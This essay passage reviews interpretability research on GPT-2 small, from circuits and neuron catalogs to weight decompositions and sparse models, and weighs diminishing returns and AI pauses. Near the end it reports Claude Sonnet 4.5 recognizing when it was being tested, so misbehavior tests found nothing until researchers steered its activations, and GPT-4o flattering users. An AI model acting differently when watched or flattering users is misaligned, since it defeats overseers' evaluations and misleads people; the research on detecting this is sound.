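Researchers have estimated how much they can explain of a few parts of the model. McDougall and colleagues accounted for 77% of the direct effect of head 10.7, one of the model's 144 heads. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the 2023 dialogue, reports that this figure fell to between 30% and 40% when the head could use only the information the researchers thought it needed to decide where to attend. Induction heads are among the best understood components in any language model, yet participants in the dialogue guessed that a program doing strict induction would recover only 10% to 20% of what these heads contribute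 to prediction. For the MLPs, Goodfire reports that its cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small had a token accuracy of 59%. But the transcoder does not explain attention, and the researchers analyzed at most 160 of its 590,000 features.

### Why the share of loss misleads

One way to measure how much of a model an explanation covers is to replace part of the model with the explanation and compute the share of loss recovered, as researchers do for sparse autoencoders. But most of the improvement in loss comes from easy predictions.

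Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program that ignores the text has a loss of 7, GPT-2 small has a loss of 3 and a frontier model has a loss of 2. Using GPT-2 small as an "explanation" of the frontier model would recover (7 − 3)/(7 − 2) = 80% of the loss without explaining anything that the frontier model does better. One participant in the dialogue made this argument about GPT-4, and estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98% of its performance would predict text only as well as GPT-3.5, but had not checked the number. *Dmitry's Koan*, an essay on what counts as an interpretation, points out that even a model that only counts short sequences of words recovers most of the loss.

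Neel Nanda and the other participants did not agree on how high the score has to be. One objection was that GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 may come from a few crucial tokens instead of a small improvement everywhere, so an explanation could miss 2% of the loss and still capture what matters. Another was that replacing any part of the model disturbs the rest, so the test itself may cause some of the lost performance.

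A better scale is how much training compute the original model had used when it first predicted text as well as the explanation does. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so a small gap in loss can correspond to most of the training compute. This scale still measures only how well the explanation performs when it replaces the model, and people also have to understand the explanation.

Stricter tests exist, but they don't yet help compare methods. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by an OpenAI researcher, all existing methods get "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest measures researchers can think of.

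### A catalog of neurons

Another approach is to list the model's parts and say what each does. In GPT-2 small, the obvious parts to list are its 36,864 MLP neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that recur when the model is retrained with different random seeds, on the theory that these are more likely to have a clear meaning. They used five retrained copies of GPT-2 small, so their catalog of neurons doesn't describe the weights OpenAI released.

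They ran 100 million tokens through the models and recorded when each neuron was active. For neuron $i$ in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four copies $m$, and subtracted the best correlation $\bar\rho$ they could get from random mixtures of neurons:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

If a neuron's best matches average 0.85 and the random mixtures average 0.25, its score is 0.60. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if it scored above 0.5. About 1,500 neurons in GPT-2 small, or 4.16%, met this threshold. The share was 1.23% in GPT-2 medium and 1.26% in Pythia-160m, and Gurnee and colleagues could not explain why it was so much higher in GPT-2 small.

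Many universal neurons were easy to describe, though most of the published examples come from GPT-2 medium. The most common kind responds to one word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responds to that letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to a token's position in the text, to grammatical features such as negation, or to topics such as places in Canada.

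The catalog also showed that, from about halfway through the network, more and more neurons raise the scores of a group of related tokens, such as years. In the last layers, many neurons lower the scores of such groups instead. These suppressing neurons are active more often when the next token does belong to the group, so they may be correcting overconfidence, as head 10.7 seems to.

A few neurons control confidence without favoring any token. They add a long vector to the running sum, in a direction that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. The sum gets longer, so the final layer normalization divides everything by a larger number. The tokens' scores move closer together, which makes the prediction less certain but hardly changes their ranking. Gurnee and colleagues found a particularly clear pair in a copy of GPT-2 small, one neuron that lowers confidence and one that raises it. To their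 knowledge, nobody had documented a mechanism for uncertainty in a language model before.

The 4.16% figure is not the share of GPT-2 small that the catalog explains, because some universal neurons have no clear interpretation, some of the other neurons do, and knowing when a neuron is active is only part of knowing what it does. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that ablating all the non-universal neurons barely changed the model's predictions, while ablating the universal ones mattered. If this holds up, the catalog covers far more of the model's behavior than its size suggests. But the non-universal neurons are the large majority, so I would want a replication before relying on this result.

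### Layer 0 by hand

One researcher tried to reverse engineer GPT-2 small by hand, one layer at a time, without using earlier findings or looking at the model's behavior on sample texts. Layer 0 is the easiest layer to start with, because the inputs to its attention heads depend only on each token and its position.

The model keeps position and token information mostly apart. About 55 of the 768 dimensions in the running sum carry position, about 670 carry information about the token, and the rest matter little for position. Deleting the token information from the 30 or so most positional dimensions slightly lowered the model's loss. Training probably hadn't already removed this information because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to represent tokens at the start and to score them at the end, so training could not change one without changing the other.

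Most of the 12 heads in layer 0 favor recent tokens, with a preference that rises roughly linearly with position, but head 5 favors the first position. The researcher had to treat layer normalization as linear, which made the predicted attention scores in one example too low by 0.5 to 1. An error that is the same for every token doesn't affect attention, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output, but it does matter in an MLP. Attention in layer 0 was the simplest part of the work, because later layers also mix information from many tokens.

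### Splitting the weights

The features of a sparse autoencoder describe what information is present in the activations without showing which weights produced it. Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each part measures how far the input points along $v_c$ and adds that much of $u_c$ to the output. If the input has no component along $v_c$, deleting the part for that token doesn't change the output. The aim is to find parts that add up to the original matrix, with as few as possible needed at any one token.

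To find them, researchers train a small extra network that gives each part an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at each token. They then multiply the part by a random number between $g$ and 1, and penalize any change in the model's predictions. The multiplication leaves a part unchanged if its importance is 1, and can shrink it by any amount, even to zero, if its importance is 0.

The random numbers prevent a mistake that simpler ablations allow. Suppose part A raises a score by 5 and part B lowers it by 5. Deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so a researcher who deletes all the supposedly unneeded parts together would wrongly conclude that neither is needed. Shrinking the two by different random amounts changes the score, which shows that they affect it.

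*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) first tests this on a two-layer toy model trained to do induction, and recovers the expected two steps. It then applies the method to GPT-2 small, using just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". This produced 96 active parts. Two parts in the first MLP were active only on pieces of Bryant's name, and one only on "Woods". Suppressing the corresponding directions in the original model made the right sport much less likely and had little effect on unrelated facts. The model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

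This shows that one can find a few weights that matter for a particular fact, but it doesn't decompose what GPT-2 small does in general. Because training only has to reproduce two sentences, it can use the spare parts to build a shortcut that the original model doesn't contain. To discourage this, Christensen and Smith replaced only some of the layers at a time during training. They also suggest that some facts originate in the first MLP. The edit may instead mostly stop the model from recognizing the name, which would make the fact harder to retrieve wherever it is stored.

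### A decomposition of a complete model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (May 2026), Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey described Goodfire's decomposition of all of a language model except its embedding and unembedding. They used a model they had trained themselves, which is as wide as GPT-2 small but has only four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method replaces some of the random ablations with adversarial ones, chosen to do as much damage as possible.

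They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were ever used. On average, 205 were needed at each token. The last column of this table shows what fraction of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Training compute recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
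| Unneeded parts randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The last row is the best test of whether the few parts picked out at each token are enough. The loss rises by only 0.23, but that leaves the model predicting text as well as it did about an eighth of the way through training. This is still a good result for a decomposition of every layer. When the largest autoencoder for GPT-4 replaced the activations of a single layer, the loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

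The decomposition resists weak attacks but not strong ones. After a 20-step search for a harmful combination of supposedly unneeded parts, the predictions differed from the original ones by a KL divergence of 0.83. After 320 steps the divergence was 40, and the predictions no longer resembled the original ones. Braun and colleagues argue that complete resistance is not necessarily desirable, but they don't know exactly how much to require.

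Braun and colleagues' study of a single prediction shows how a search for circuits can mislead. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The smallest set of parts they found that still predicts "her" has six, forming two neat paths. One carries the information that the princess is female, and the other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. These six parts alone give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does. But when an adversary could choose how strongly the other parts acted, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit that mostly survived such attacks needed 150 parts, and the researchers did not try to explain all of them.

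Similarly, the 26-head IOI circuit usually gave the right name even when GPT-2 small gave the wrong one. Braun and colleagues think small circuits are misleading in this way in much of the research on finding circuits.

They also found that heads may be the wrong unit for attention. In their model's second layer, one query part and one key part together make several heads attend to recent tokens. A diagram with one box labeled "previous-token head" would not show that this behavior is spread across the layer.

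### Back to GPT-2 small

Cao and colleagues have since split all 72 of GPT-2 small's main weight matrices into parts and used the parts to study the IOI circuit. Their method ties each part to a feature of the activations and trains it to reproduce the output of the matrix it came from. This is easier than tracing every error back from the final prediction.

To compare their method with Goodfire's, they gave a language model five texts, four that activated one part and one that activated a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For one matrix in GPT-2 small's first MLP, the language model succeeded 68% of the time with their parts and 37% with Goodfire's. On larger models, its success rate with Goodfire's parts was close to chance. The comparison comes from the developers of the rival method, but they also tried a setting that should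 have favored Goodfire's and got similar results on the larger models.

GPT-2 small now has a list of parts that covers the main weight matrices in all 12 layers, but people understand few of the entries. These matrices hold about 85 million of the model's 124 million parameters. Nearly all the rest are in the token and position embeddings, which the list leaves out. If checking one entry took a minute, checking all 442,368 would take one person nearly four working years, not counting the time needed to study how the parts interact. Some entries are also too coarse. For example, one part of induction head 5.5 represents "a token that follows a name", but the IOI task requires "the token that follows John".

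### Building a model that is easier to read

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by training a model to be simple in the first place. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, training models with GPT-2's general design on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

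They compared these with ordinary models that predict code equally well, on 20 simple tasks. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. One of them decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

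The complete circuit has nine connections. For comparison, the IOI circuit consists of 26 whole heads and doesn't explain the MLPs.

Another circuit determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list. One of its heads estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that this would fail on long lists, because the same two brackets contribute less to an average over more tokens. The model and ordinary models of similar ability all made this mistake. This was a good test of the explanation because nobody had designed the task to reveal that error.

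The three circuits interpreted by hand were chosen because they looked simple, and each still took about a day. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* says that randomly chosen neurons and connections are not nearly as easy to understand as those in the published circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. But there is no figure for how much of a whole weight-sparse model anyone understands.

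Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable. They don't expect such models ever to reach the frontier. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* instead expresses the hope that fully understanding a model at the level of GPT-1 would teach researchers how to understand one at the level of GPT-2. A commenter on the post doubted that full understanding is possible, because answering any question about a model with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. The commenter had been more optimistic before learning about self-repair and negative heads.

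Researchers who build a new model can control its training data, its size and how sparse its connections are. They can also save it at every stage of training and train it again from another seed, which they cannot do with OpenAI's GPT-2 small. However, they are then no longer studying the model they wanted to explain. A circuit in a sparse model shows one way to close a quoted string, but an ordinary model may do it differently.

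Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside a fixed ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark into the signal for a single one, and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit to make the model end a line with a colon had a weaker effect. The ordinary model in both tests had four layers, a third as many as GPT-2 small.

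## What the cases show about insight per paper

Insight per paper on GPT-2 small probably fell after 2023, at least for papers that explain one more narrow behavior. The evidence is thin, though, and researchers have not run out of things to explain. Here are the six lines of work side by side:

| Line of work | First finding | Later additions | Corrections | Still unexplained | In other models |
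| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction heads | Pairs of heads continue repeated text (2021, in toy models) | Other heads copy meanings or represent tasks; 5.1 and 5.5 need matches of different lengths | They matter less for learning from examples than many had assumed | How much of GPT-2 small's in-context learning they do | Literal copying holds widely |
| IOI circuit | 26 heads detect the repeated name and copy the other one (2022) | The object can cause mistakes; changing three heads usually switches the answer | The position signal; much lower scores under stricter tests | The later MLPs; much of the variation between prompts | The broad steps hold, the individual heads don't |
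| Self-repair | Backup heads replace name movers (2022) | Copy suppression; rescaling; the straight-line dose account | Dropout isn't required | What makes most backup heads take over | Holds widely |
| Greater-than and circuit search | Late MLPs favor later years (2023) | Much faster searches; features for narrow ranges of years | Agreement with published circuits is a flawed standard | How the MLPs compare two numbers | The search methods work; the circuit's status is unclear |
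| Sparse autoencoders | Readable features at every layer (2024) | New details about known heads | Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more useful features | Which features the model really uses | The same weaknesses appear |
| Whole model | A catalog of neurons that recur across training runs (2024) | A list of parts for all 72 main weight matrices (2026) | Small circuits and high loss scores can both mislead | Most of the model | Some kinds of neuron recur |

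Work on induction heads, IOI, self-repair and greater-than each began with an outline that researchers still use. Later papers filled in details and found where the outline fails. Work on sparse autoencoders and whole-model explanations began with a tool or an inventory, and much of what researchers learned afterwards was about the tools.

Details also carry over to other models less well than outlines do, as was the case with the IOI circuit. So even if researchers kept adding correct details at a steady pace, they might learn less about language models in general from each one.

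There is little sign that researchers have nearly run out of things to learn from GPT-2 small. They have filled only some of the gaps that the Redwood team listed in 2022, and apparently nobody has worked out what the later MLPs contribute.

### Which findings count

Some findings turn out to be wrong and others lead nowhere, so a count of insights needs criteria. The ones used here are that the finding was new, that its main claim held when other researchers retested it, and that somebody used it beyond its first task. The last can mean using it to explain another behavior, finding the same thing in another model, or treating it as a known answer when testing a method. These are the main candidates, by the year of the paper that reported them:

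| Year | Finding | Retested by others | Used beyond the first task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | The IOI heads detect the repeated name, then copy the other one | Held, with details corrected | Yes |
| 2022 | Other heads take over after an ablation | Held | Yes |
| 2023 | Late MLPs favor years after the start year | Held | Yes |
| 2023 | Head 10.7 suppresses words that the model is about to repeat | Held | Yes |
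| 2024 | Features of MLP 10 respond to ranges of start years | Partly held | No |
| 2024 | The position signal in IOI depends on "and" | No known retest | No |
| 2024 | Heads 5.1 and 5.5 need matches of different lengths | No known retest | No |
| 2025 | A few parts of the first MLP matter for particular facts about athletes | No known retest | No |
| 2026 | The object can make the model choose the wrong name | Too recent | Too recent |
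| 2026 | Later components respond to an ablation roughly in proportion to its dose | Too recent | Yes, it came from larger models |

All four findings from 2022 and 2023 meet the criteria, and none of the later ones clearly does. Some of these verdicts are debatable. The order of steps in the IOI circuit survived, but the circuit failed the Redwood team's own completeness test and did poorly under causal scrubbing. Anyone who requires the whole 26-head explanation to survive would exclude the IOI finding.

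Induction heads are not in the table because Anthropic found them in other models. *The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo et al., 2026) mistakenly says that researchers discovered them in GPT-2, and uses them as an example of what the study of one model can reveal.

The criteria also favor older findings, because retesting and reuse take time, so comparing findings at the same age is fairer. By the end of 2024, two years after the IOI paper, other researchers had tested its circuit in several ways and were using it to evaluate automated searches. The 2024 finding about "and" is now about as old as the IOI paper was then, and apparently no other group has retested it. This still suggests a decline, though it compares the most famous result in the field with an ordinary one.

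The table also leaves out corrections. In 2024 Miller and colleagues showed that a circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on the method used to test it, and this holds for circuits in any model. That same year, two groups working on GPT-2 small found that sparse autoencoders could reconstruct activations well and still miss what mattered to the model's answer. Researchers then found related problems in Gemma and Pythia. If findings about method count, both results meet the criteria, and the table would have entries for 2024.

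### Output divided by effort

Economists would call insight per paper a crude measure of research productivity, which is output divided by the effort that went into it:

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{research output}}{\text{research effort}}$$

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found sharp declines in research productivity in various industries, products and firms. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen to less than an eighteenth of what it was, a decline of about 7% a year over roughly four decades. Chips kept improving because companies hired more researchers.

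The size of such a decline depends on how one measures output. Bloom and colleagues measure growth in proportion to what already exists. Doubling from a billion transistors adds far more transistors than doubling from 2,000, so counting the transistors added per researcher would show an enormous rise over the same period. Suppose, similarly, that every paper on GPT-2 small adds one solid finding. A paper adds 10% to researchers' knowledge when they know ten things about the model, but only 1% when they know a hundred. Productivity has then fallen tenfold on the proportional measure and not at all on the absolute one. The tally above is absolute, which makes a decline harder to find.

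Effort is even harder to measure than output. Papers don't report the hours behind them, and a general web search and three searches of the preprint server arXiv turned up no yearly count of papers about GPT-2 small. The available counts cover the whole field. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that mechanistic interpretability reached 100 papers at three venues in 2025, after growing 3.7-fold, and suggests it could reach 300 to 500 a year by 2027. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) lists 477 papers in the interpretability track of two language-processing conferences, but doesn't sort them by the model they studied.

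Searching for the model's name would not solve this. A full-text search for "GPT-2 small" would return *From Insights to Actions*, because its bibliography includes the IOI paper. It would also return *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, which uses GPT-2 small models to study how they learn and so isn't a study of the weights OpenAI released.

This very rough count includes only papers that experimented on the released weights, drawn from the dated studies discussed so far and a 2024 paper on acronyms described below. It covers one from 2022, four from 2023, about twelve from 2024, about six from 2025 and about thirteen from 2026. The five papers from 2022 and 2023 produced four findings that meet the criteria, and the roughly eighteen from 2024 and 2025 produced none, or two if corrections count.

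The early papers are in this sample largely because their findings lasted, so these numbers can't establish that the apparent collapse is real. Any forgotten paper from 2023 is missing, while the recent papers have had no time to be forgotten. The sample also covers only six themes, and it leans towards 2026 because recent work shows how the old results have held up. It shows that people kept publishing on GPT-2 small, but not whether they published more or less each year.

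A better measure would start from a catalog of findings. *Modelpedia* (2026) describes the beginnings of one. Its developers scored papers accepted at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, in 2024 and 2025, and selected 972 that seemed likely to contain a finding about an existing model. A language model then extracted 1,026 findings and had to provide a supporting quotation for each entity it named. About 45% of the selected papers from 2025 contained no finding about an existing model, which is a reason not to measure insight by counting papers.

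The catalog can't yet show whether research on GPT-2 small has reached diminishing returns. The published analysis groups models into families, covers two years of one conference, and does not check whether the claims it includes are true. But each entry records which model a finding concerns and whether the evidence came from intervening inside it. If the developers extended the catalog back to 2019 and added later retests, someone could repeat the tally above with much less risk of selective memory.

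### Other reasons for a decline

If insight per paper did fall, only some of the possible reasons have to do with GPT-2 small becoming harder to learn from.

Leading researchers moved to newer models. Biecek and colleagues write that interest in a model's behavior drops sharply once another model beats it on the leaderboards, even if people still use it widely. In the *Modelpedia* catalog, the Llama, GPT and Mistral families get the most attention among language models. Such departures reduce total output, but they reduce insight per paper only if the people who left were better at finding insights than those who stayed, or took the best ideas with them. That is plausible here, since the dose account of self-repair came from work on larger models, but nobody has compared the two groups.

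Researchers also took the easy tasks first. The Redwood team's 2022 list of suitable behaviors already included forming acronyms, and *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) identified a circuit for three-letter ones, again by activation patching. The choice of task suggests that researchers were still picking behaviors that were easy to study two years later. This pattern is more a cause of diminishing returns than an alternative explanation. But if it is the main cause, the decline reflects the order in which people chose their problems, and the remaining behaviors might yield as much insight as the early ones to anyone able to do the extra work.

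Beginners may also have lowered the average insight per paper. GPT-2 small became the model on which people learn the methods, and soon after the IOI paper Redwood Research invited newcomers to a research sprint. Suppose experienced researchers write four papers a year and make two lasting findings, an average of 0.5 per paper. If their output stays the same but newcomers add twelve papers that mostly repeat known methods and contain no lasting findings, the average falls to 0.125, even though the model is no harder to study. To test this, one could follow the same researchers over time, or count only papers by people who had published on the subject before.

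The way people give credit may hide progress. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI points out that a result under a stricter test often looks no more impressive than an earlier result under a weak one, so few people want to write that paper. The record on IOI fits this, since the circuit scored far lower on Variengien's stricter test. Researchers learned something important about what the first score meant, even though the scores alone look like a step backwards. *Modelpedia* adds that an observation in a paper's appendix is effectively lost, so the visible record reflects what was publishable.

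All of these probably contributed. The selection of easy tasks is the best documented, because the Redwood team announced its criteria in advance. The influence of beginners is the most speculative, since none of the sources sorts papers by the researchers' experience.

### What a control group would look like

An experiment that could separate these explanations would need as its control a model that is similar to GPT-2 small but that hardly anyone has studied. The five models that Stanford researchers trained from different seeds come close, since they share GPT-2 small's architecture and only a few papers have examined them.

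One would then randomly assign research teams to GPT-2 small or to one of the fresh models, give them the same tools and six months, and count the findings that later meet the criteria. Random assignment would prevent the best researchers from all choosing the same option. A team could locate a fresh model's induction heads within minutes using a known method, so only findings that had not been made before in any model should count.

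If teams on the fresh models discovered more, earlier work had probably already found some of what was easy to find in GPT-2 small. If both groups discovered equally little, the cause would have to be something they share, such as the methods or a general shortage of easy behaviors in models this size. A third group could work on much newer models, to measure how much researchers gain by switching to them.

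The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the teams on GPT-2 small made 5 qualifying findings and the teams on fresh models made 8. If GPT-2 small and the fresh models were equally productive to study, a split at least that uneven would occur more than half the time. The actual record has four clear successes and no control group, so we can't use it to tell these explanations apart.

### Fixed systems in biology

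Biologists have studied some fixed systems for much longer. In 1986 John White and colleagues published the first nearly complete wiring diagram of any animal's nervous system, that of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. They had traced the connections through electron microscope images of thin slices. The diagram became a starting point for further research.

Researchers kept learning from the worm as their tools improved. In 2019 one group published wiring diagrams for both sexes. In 2021 another compared eight genetically identical worms of different ages and found that many connections differ between individuals, much as models trained the same way differ in which heads do a job. In 2023 a third group stimulated neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded. The responses differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also communicate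 by chemicals that act away from their direct connections.

This is a good argument against concluding from a few slow years that there is nothing left to learn from a small system. But most of the later discoveries about the worm depended on new measurements. Biologists in 1986 could see the connections but couldn't record the activity of hundreds of neurons at once. Anyone who downloaded GPT-2 small in 2019 could read every weight and record every activation exactly. A new tool for that model, such as the cross-layer transcoder Goodfire trained on 100 million tokens of web text, can only reorganize numbers that were already available.

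The comparison can therefore support either side. GPT-2 small might stop yielding insights sooner than the worm did because it has no hidden data left to measure. Or the obstacle might be a shortage of good ideas, and progress could resume when somebody has one. The dose account arrived late, which suggests the second explanation. Biologists can also breed mutants and examine new individuals, but there is only one GPT-2 small. And the worm's history doesn't show that productivity held up, because many laboratories worked on it and nobody has divided their results by their effort here.

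Biecek and colleagues draw a similar lesson from neuroscience, where Brenda Milner's study of a single patient, H.M., over more than fifty years revealed the role of the hippocampus in forming memories. They argue that single cases suggest how a system is organized and that group studies then test how general the result is. Work on IOI roughly followed this pattern. Researchers found the signal for the repeated name in GPT-2 small, and Schiffman later tested for it in six models. But H.M. was informative because of a rare injury, while GPT-2 small is an ordinary model that was convenient to study, so its peculiarities are less likely to reveal something general.

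### How researchers judge the record

People who know this work well disagree about how valuable it is. In an online forum's annual review of posts from 2022, two reviewers endorsed the IOI work with votes of 9 and 4, on a scale that also allowed negative votes.

Neel Nanda, who voted 9, valued the paper mostly for what it made possible. It demonstrated path patching, revealed backup heads and negative heads, and led directly to the work on copy suppression that Nanda supervised. Its worked example of a circuit was also useful for teaching. But in early 2024 Nanda already thought that finding circuits for one task after another was reaching diminishing returns, though he still hoped for at least ten worked examples in small and medium models. This judgment concerns insight, not usefulness for safety, and it agrees with the tally above.

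The reviewer who voted 4 also praised the paper for studying a real language model and for exposing the pitfalls of ablation. The reviewer objected that the task was unusually rule-like, that early drafts described it misleadingly, and that the circuit was probably incomplete and fitted too closely to one measure. The Redwood team compared the circuit's average logit difference with the model's, so errors in opposite directions could cancel. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's is 1 on one and 5 on the other. Both average 3, although the circuit is off by 2 on each prompt. According to the reviewer, the circuit does much worse if one averages the sizes of the errors instead.

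The two reviewers hardly disagree about the facts, but one gave more weight to the research that followed and the other to how well the explanation held up. Anyone who counts insights also has to choose how much weight to give each.

By December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had turned to practical problems. In the talk explaining this change, Nanda described work at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tests for misbehavior had found none, but the model had become much better at recognizing when it was being tested. Researchers compared its activations on prompts about being in a test and prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference. The model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, so the evaluations became informative again.

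Nanda concluded that the problem had only recently become possible to study, because earlier models didn't recognize tests well enough. Nanda also concluded that years of attempts at complete reverse engineering had contributed nothing to the solution, which used a very simple method. Nanda reported learning little from the team's first six months of work on sparse autoencoders in 2024, when it judged them by reconstruction. The team made more progress after it began asking what it could do with them. It now advises against starting by default with models as small as GPT-2 small, because they are so far from the frontier that researchers may end up studying quirks that don't generalize.

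This argument is mainly about how much each further paper contributes to safety. It is convincing on that point, because no amount of work on GPT-2 small would have revealed how a much stronger model behaves when it recognizes that it is being tested.

Gao defends the ambition that Nanda's team gave up. Gao compares working without mechanistic understanding to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, which gives a partial and often misleading picture, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. Gao also argues that future systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, so knowledge of why a method works should last longer than a method that merely happens to work. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* also cites shrinking circuits as evidence of progress. The heads in the IOI circuit have 1,664 channels in total (64 each), while the newer circuits in weight-sparse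 models explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and pass a somewhat stricter test.

That is real progress, but as Gao acknowledges, it came from training new models to be simple. It is therefore better evidence for ambitious interpretability than for continuing to study a fixed model. Gao guesses that the methods will extend to existing models. If they do, GPT-2 small could become a productive subject again.

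Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, go much further than Nanda and call the returns "roughly nonexistent". They argue that because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, any explanation short enough for a person to grasp will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. As evidence, they list methods that disappointed, including saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter to a model but barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. They also cite a 2023 study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, in which researchers took months to find components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

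The IOI work partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about unusual cases. Zhang and colleagues could reproduce most of the model's mistakes, but only with a much larger circuit. Hendrycks and Hiscott have the better case on the separate question of whether people can still use explanations that grow like this in a frontier model. Their claim that no finding has stood the test of time is too strong, since induction heads have. They also have an alternative to promote, representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop and which works with patterns of activity across many neurons.

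Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to several such criticisms. Potts says that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, a type of language model that does not rely mainly on attention. This use goes well beyond the finding's first task, and it improved a product rather than another explanation. But Potts concedes the point about safety. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed from its behavior and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, circuits played no part. Writing in August 2025, Potts could not name a success story for safety. The work on Sonnet 4.5 that Nanda described a few months later may be one, though it needed no circuits either.

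For the wider field, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) reports that even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable research, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who considered the work insufficiently actionable. It also cites an earlier analysis showing that other researchers mostly credit interpretability papers for ideas, and seldom for changing how they train, design or evaluate models. The paper says that simple tasks and small models are useful for controlled tests, but that the results may not carry over to realistic use.

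Nanda and Gao agree that nobody is close to fully explaining a language model, so their dispute is largely about how long to keep trying. Nanda's team looks for some sign of success within about two weeks and otherwise changes its approach. A commenter who sided with Gao thought a research program was promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. By that standard, even the slow years on GPT-2 small are weak evidence against the research, because circuit work on the model began only in 2022.

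## What this suggests about studying frozen frontier models during a pause

The record on GPT-2 small suggests an argument against long pauses in AI development:

1. A pause fixes the strongest model that researchers can study.
2. Research on a fixed model yields less insight as time goes on.
3. So each further year of a pause adds less understanding than the year before.

This conclusion is only about the value of each added year. Researchers would still learn more in a ten-year pause than in a two-year one. And if they need a certain level of understanding before anyone can safely build the next model, slow progress may require a longer pause.

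The premises are also open to doubt. A pause might stop only the largest training runs, so researchers could keep building smaller models. Insight per paper on GPT-2 small probably fell, but we can't tell from the record how fast or why. A pause could also give people time for work other than interpretability, such as improving security, which would be just as valuable whether or not interpretability research had stalled. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories want the option of more time to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They warn that AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand it, but the statement doesn't mention interpretability.

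### Whether safety research needs stronger models

In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, one opponent of a pause argued that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, would stall without stronger models. In this view, researchers make progress by building a system, seeing how it misbehaves, correcting it and trying again. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to models no more powerful than GPT-4. The opponent thought developers could already align those models fairly well, so researchers would soon have had few new failures to learn from.

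As evidence, the opponent cited the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, calling it the last "pause". Researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they mostly worked on theory, with an occasional toy experiment. The opponent thought this work had achieved very little and had spread some misleading ideas. In a new pause, plausible but false ideas might again survive because nobody could test them.

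That period is a weak comparison, because a pause now would leave researchers with far more capable systems than they had then. Having a model to study was also not enough. GPT-2 small was available from 2019, but researchers first described a detailed circuit in it in 2022.

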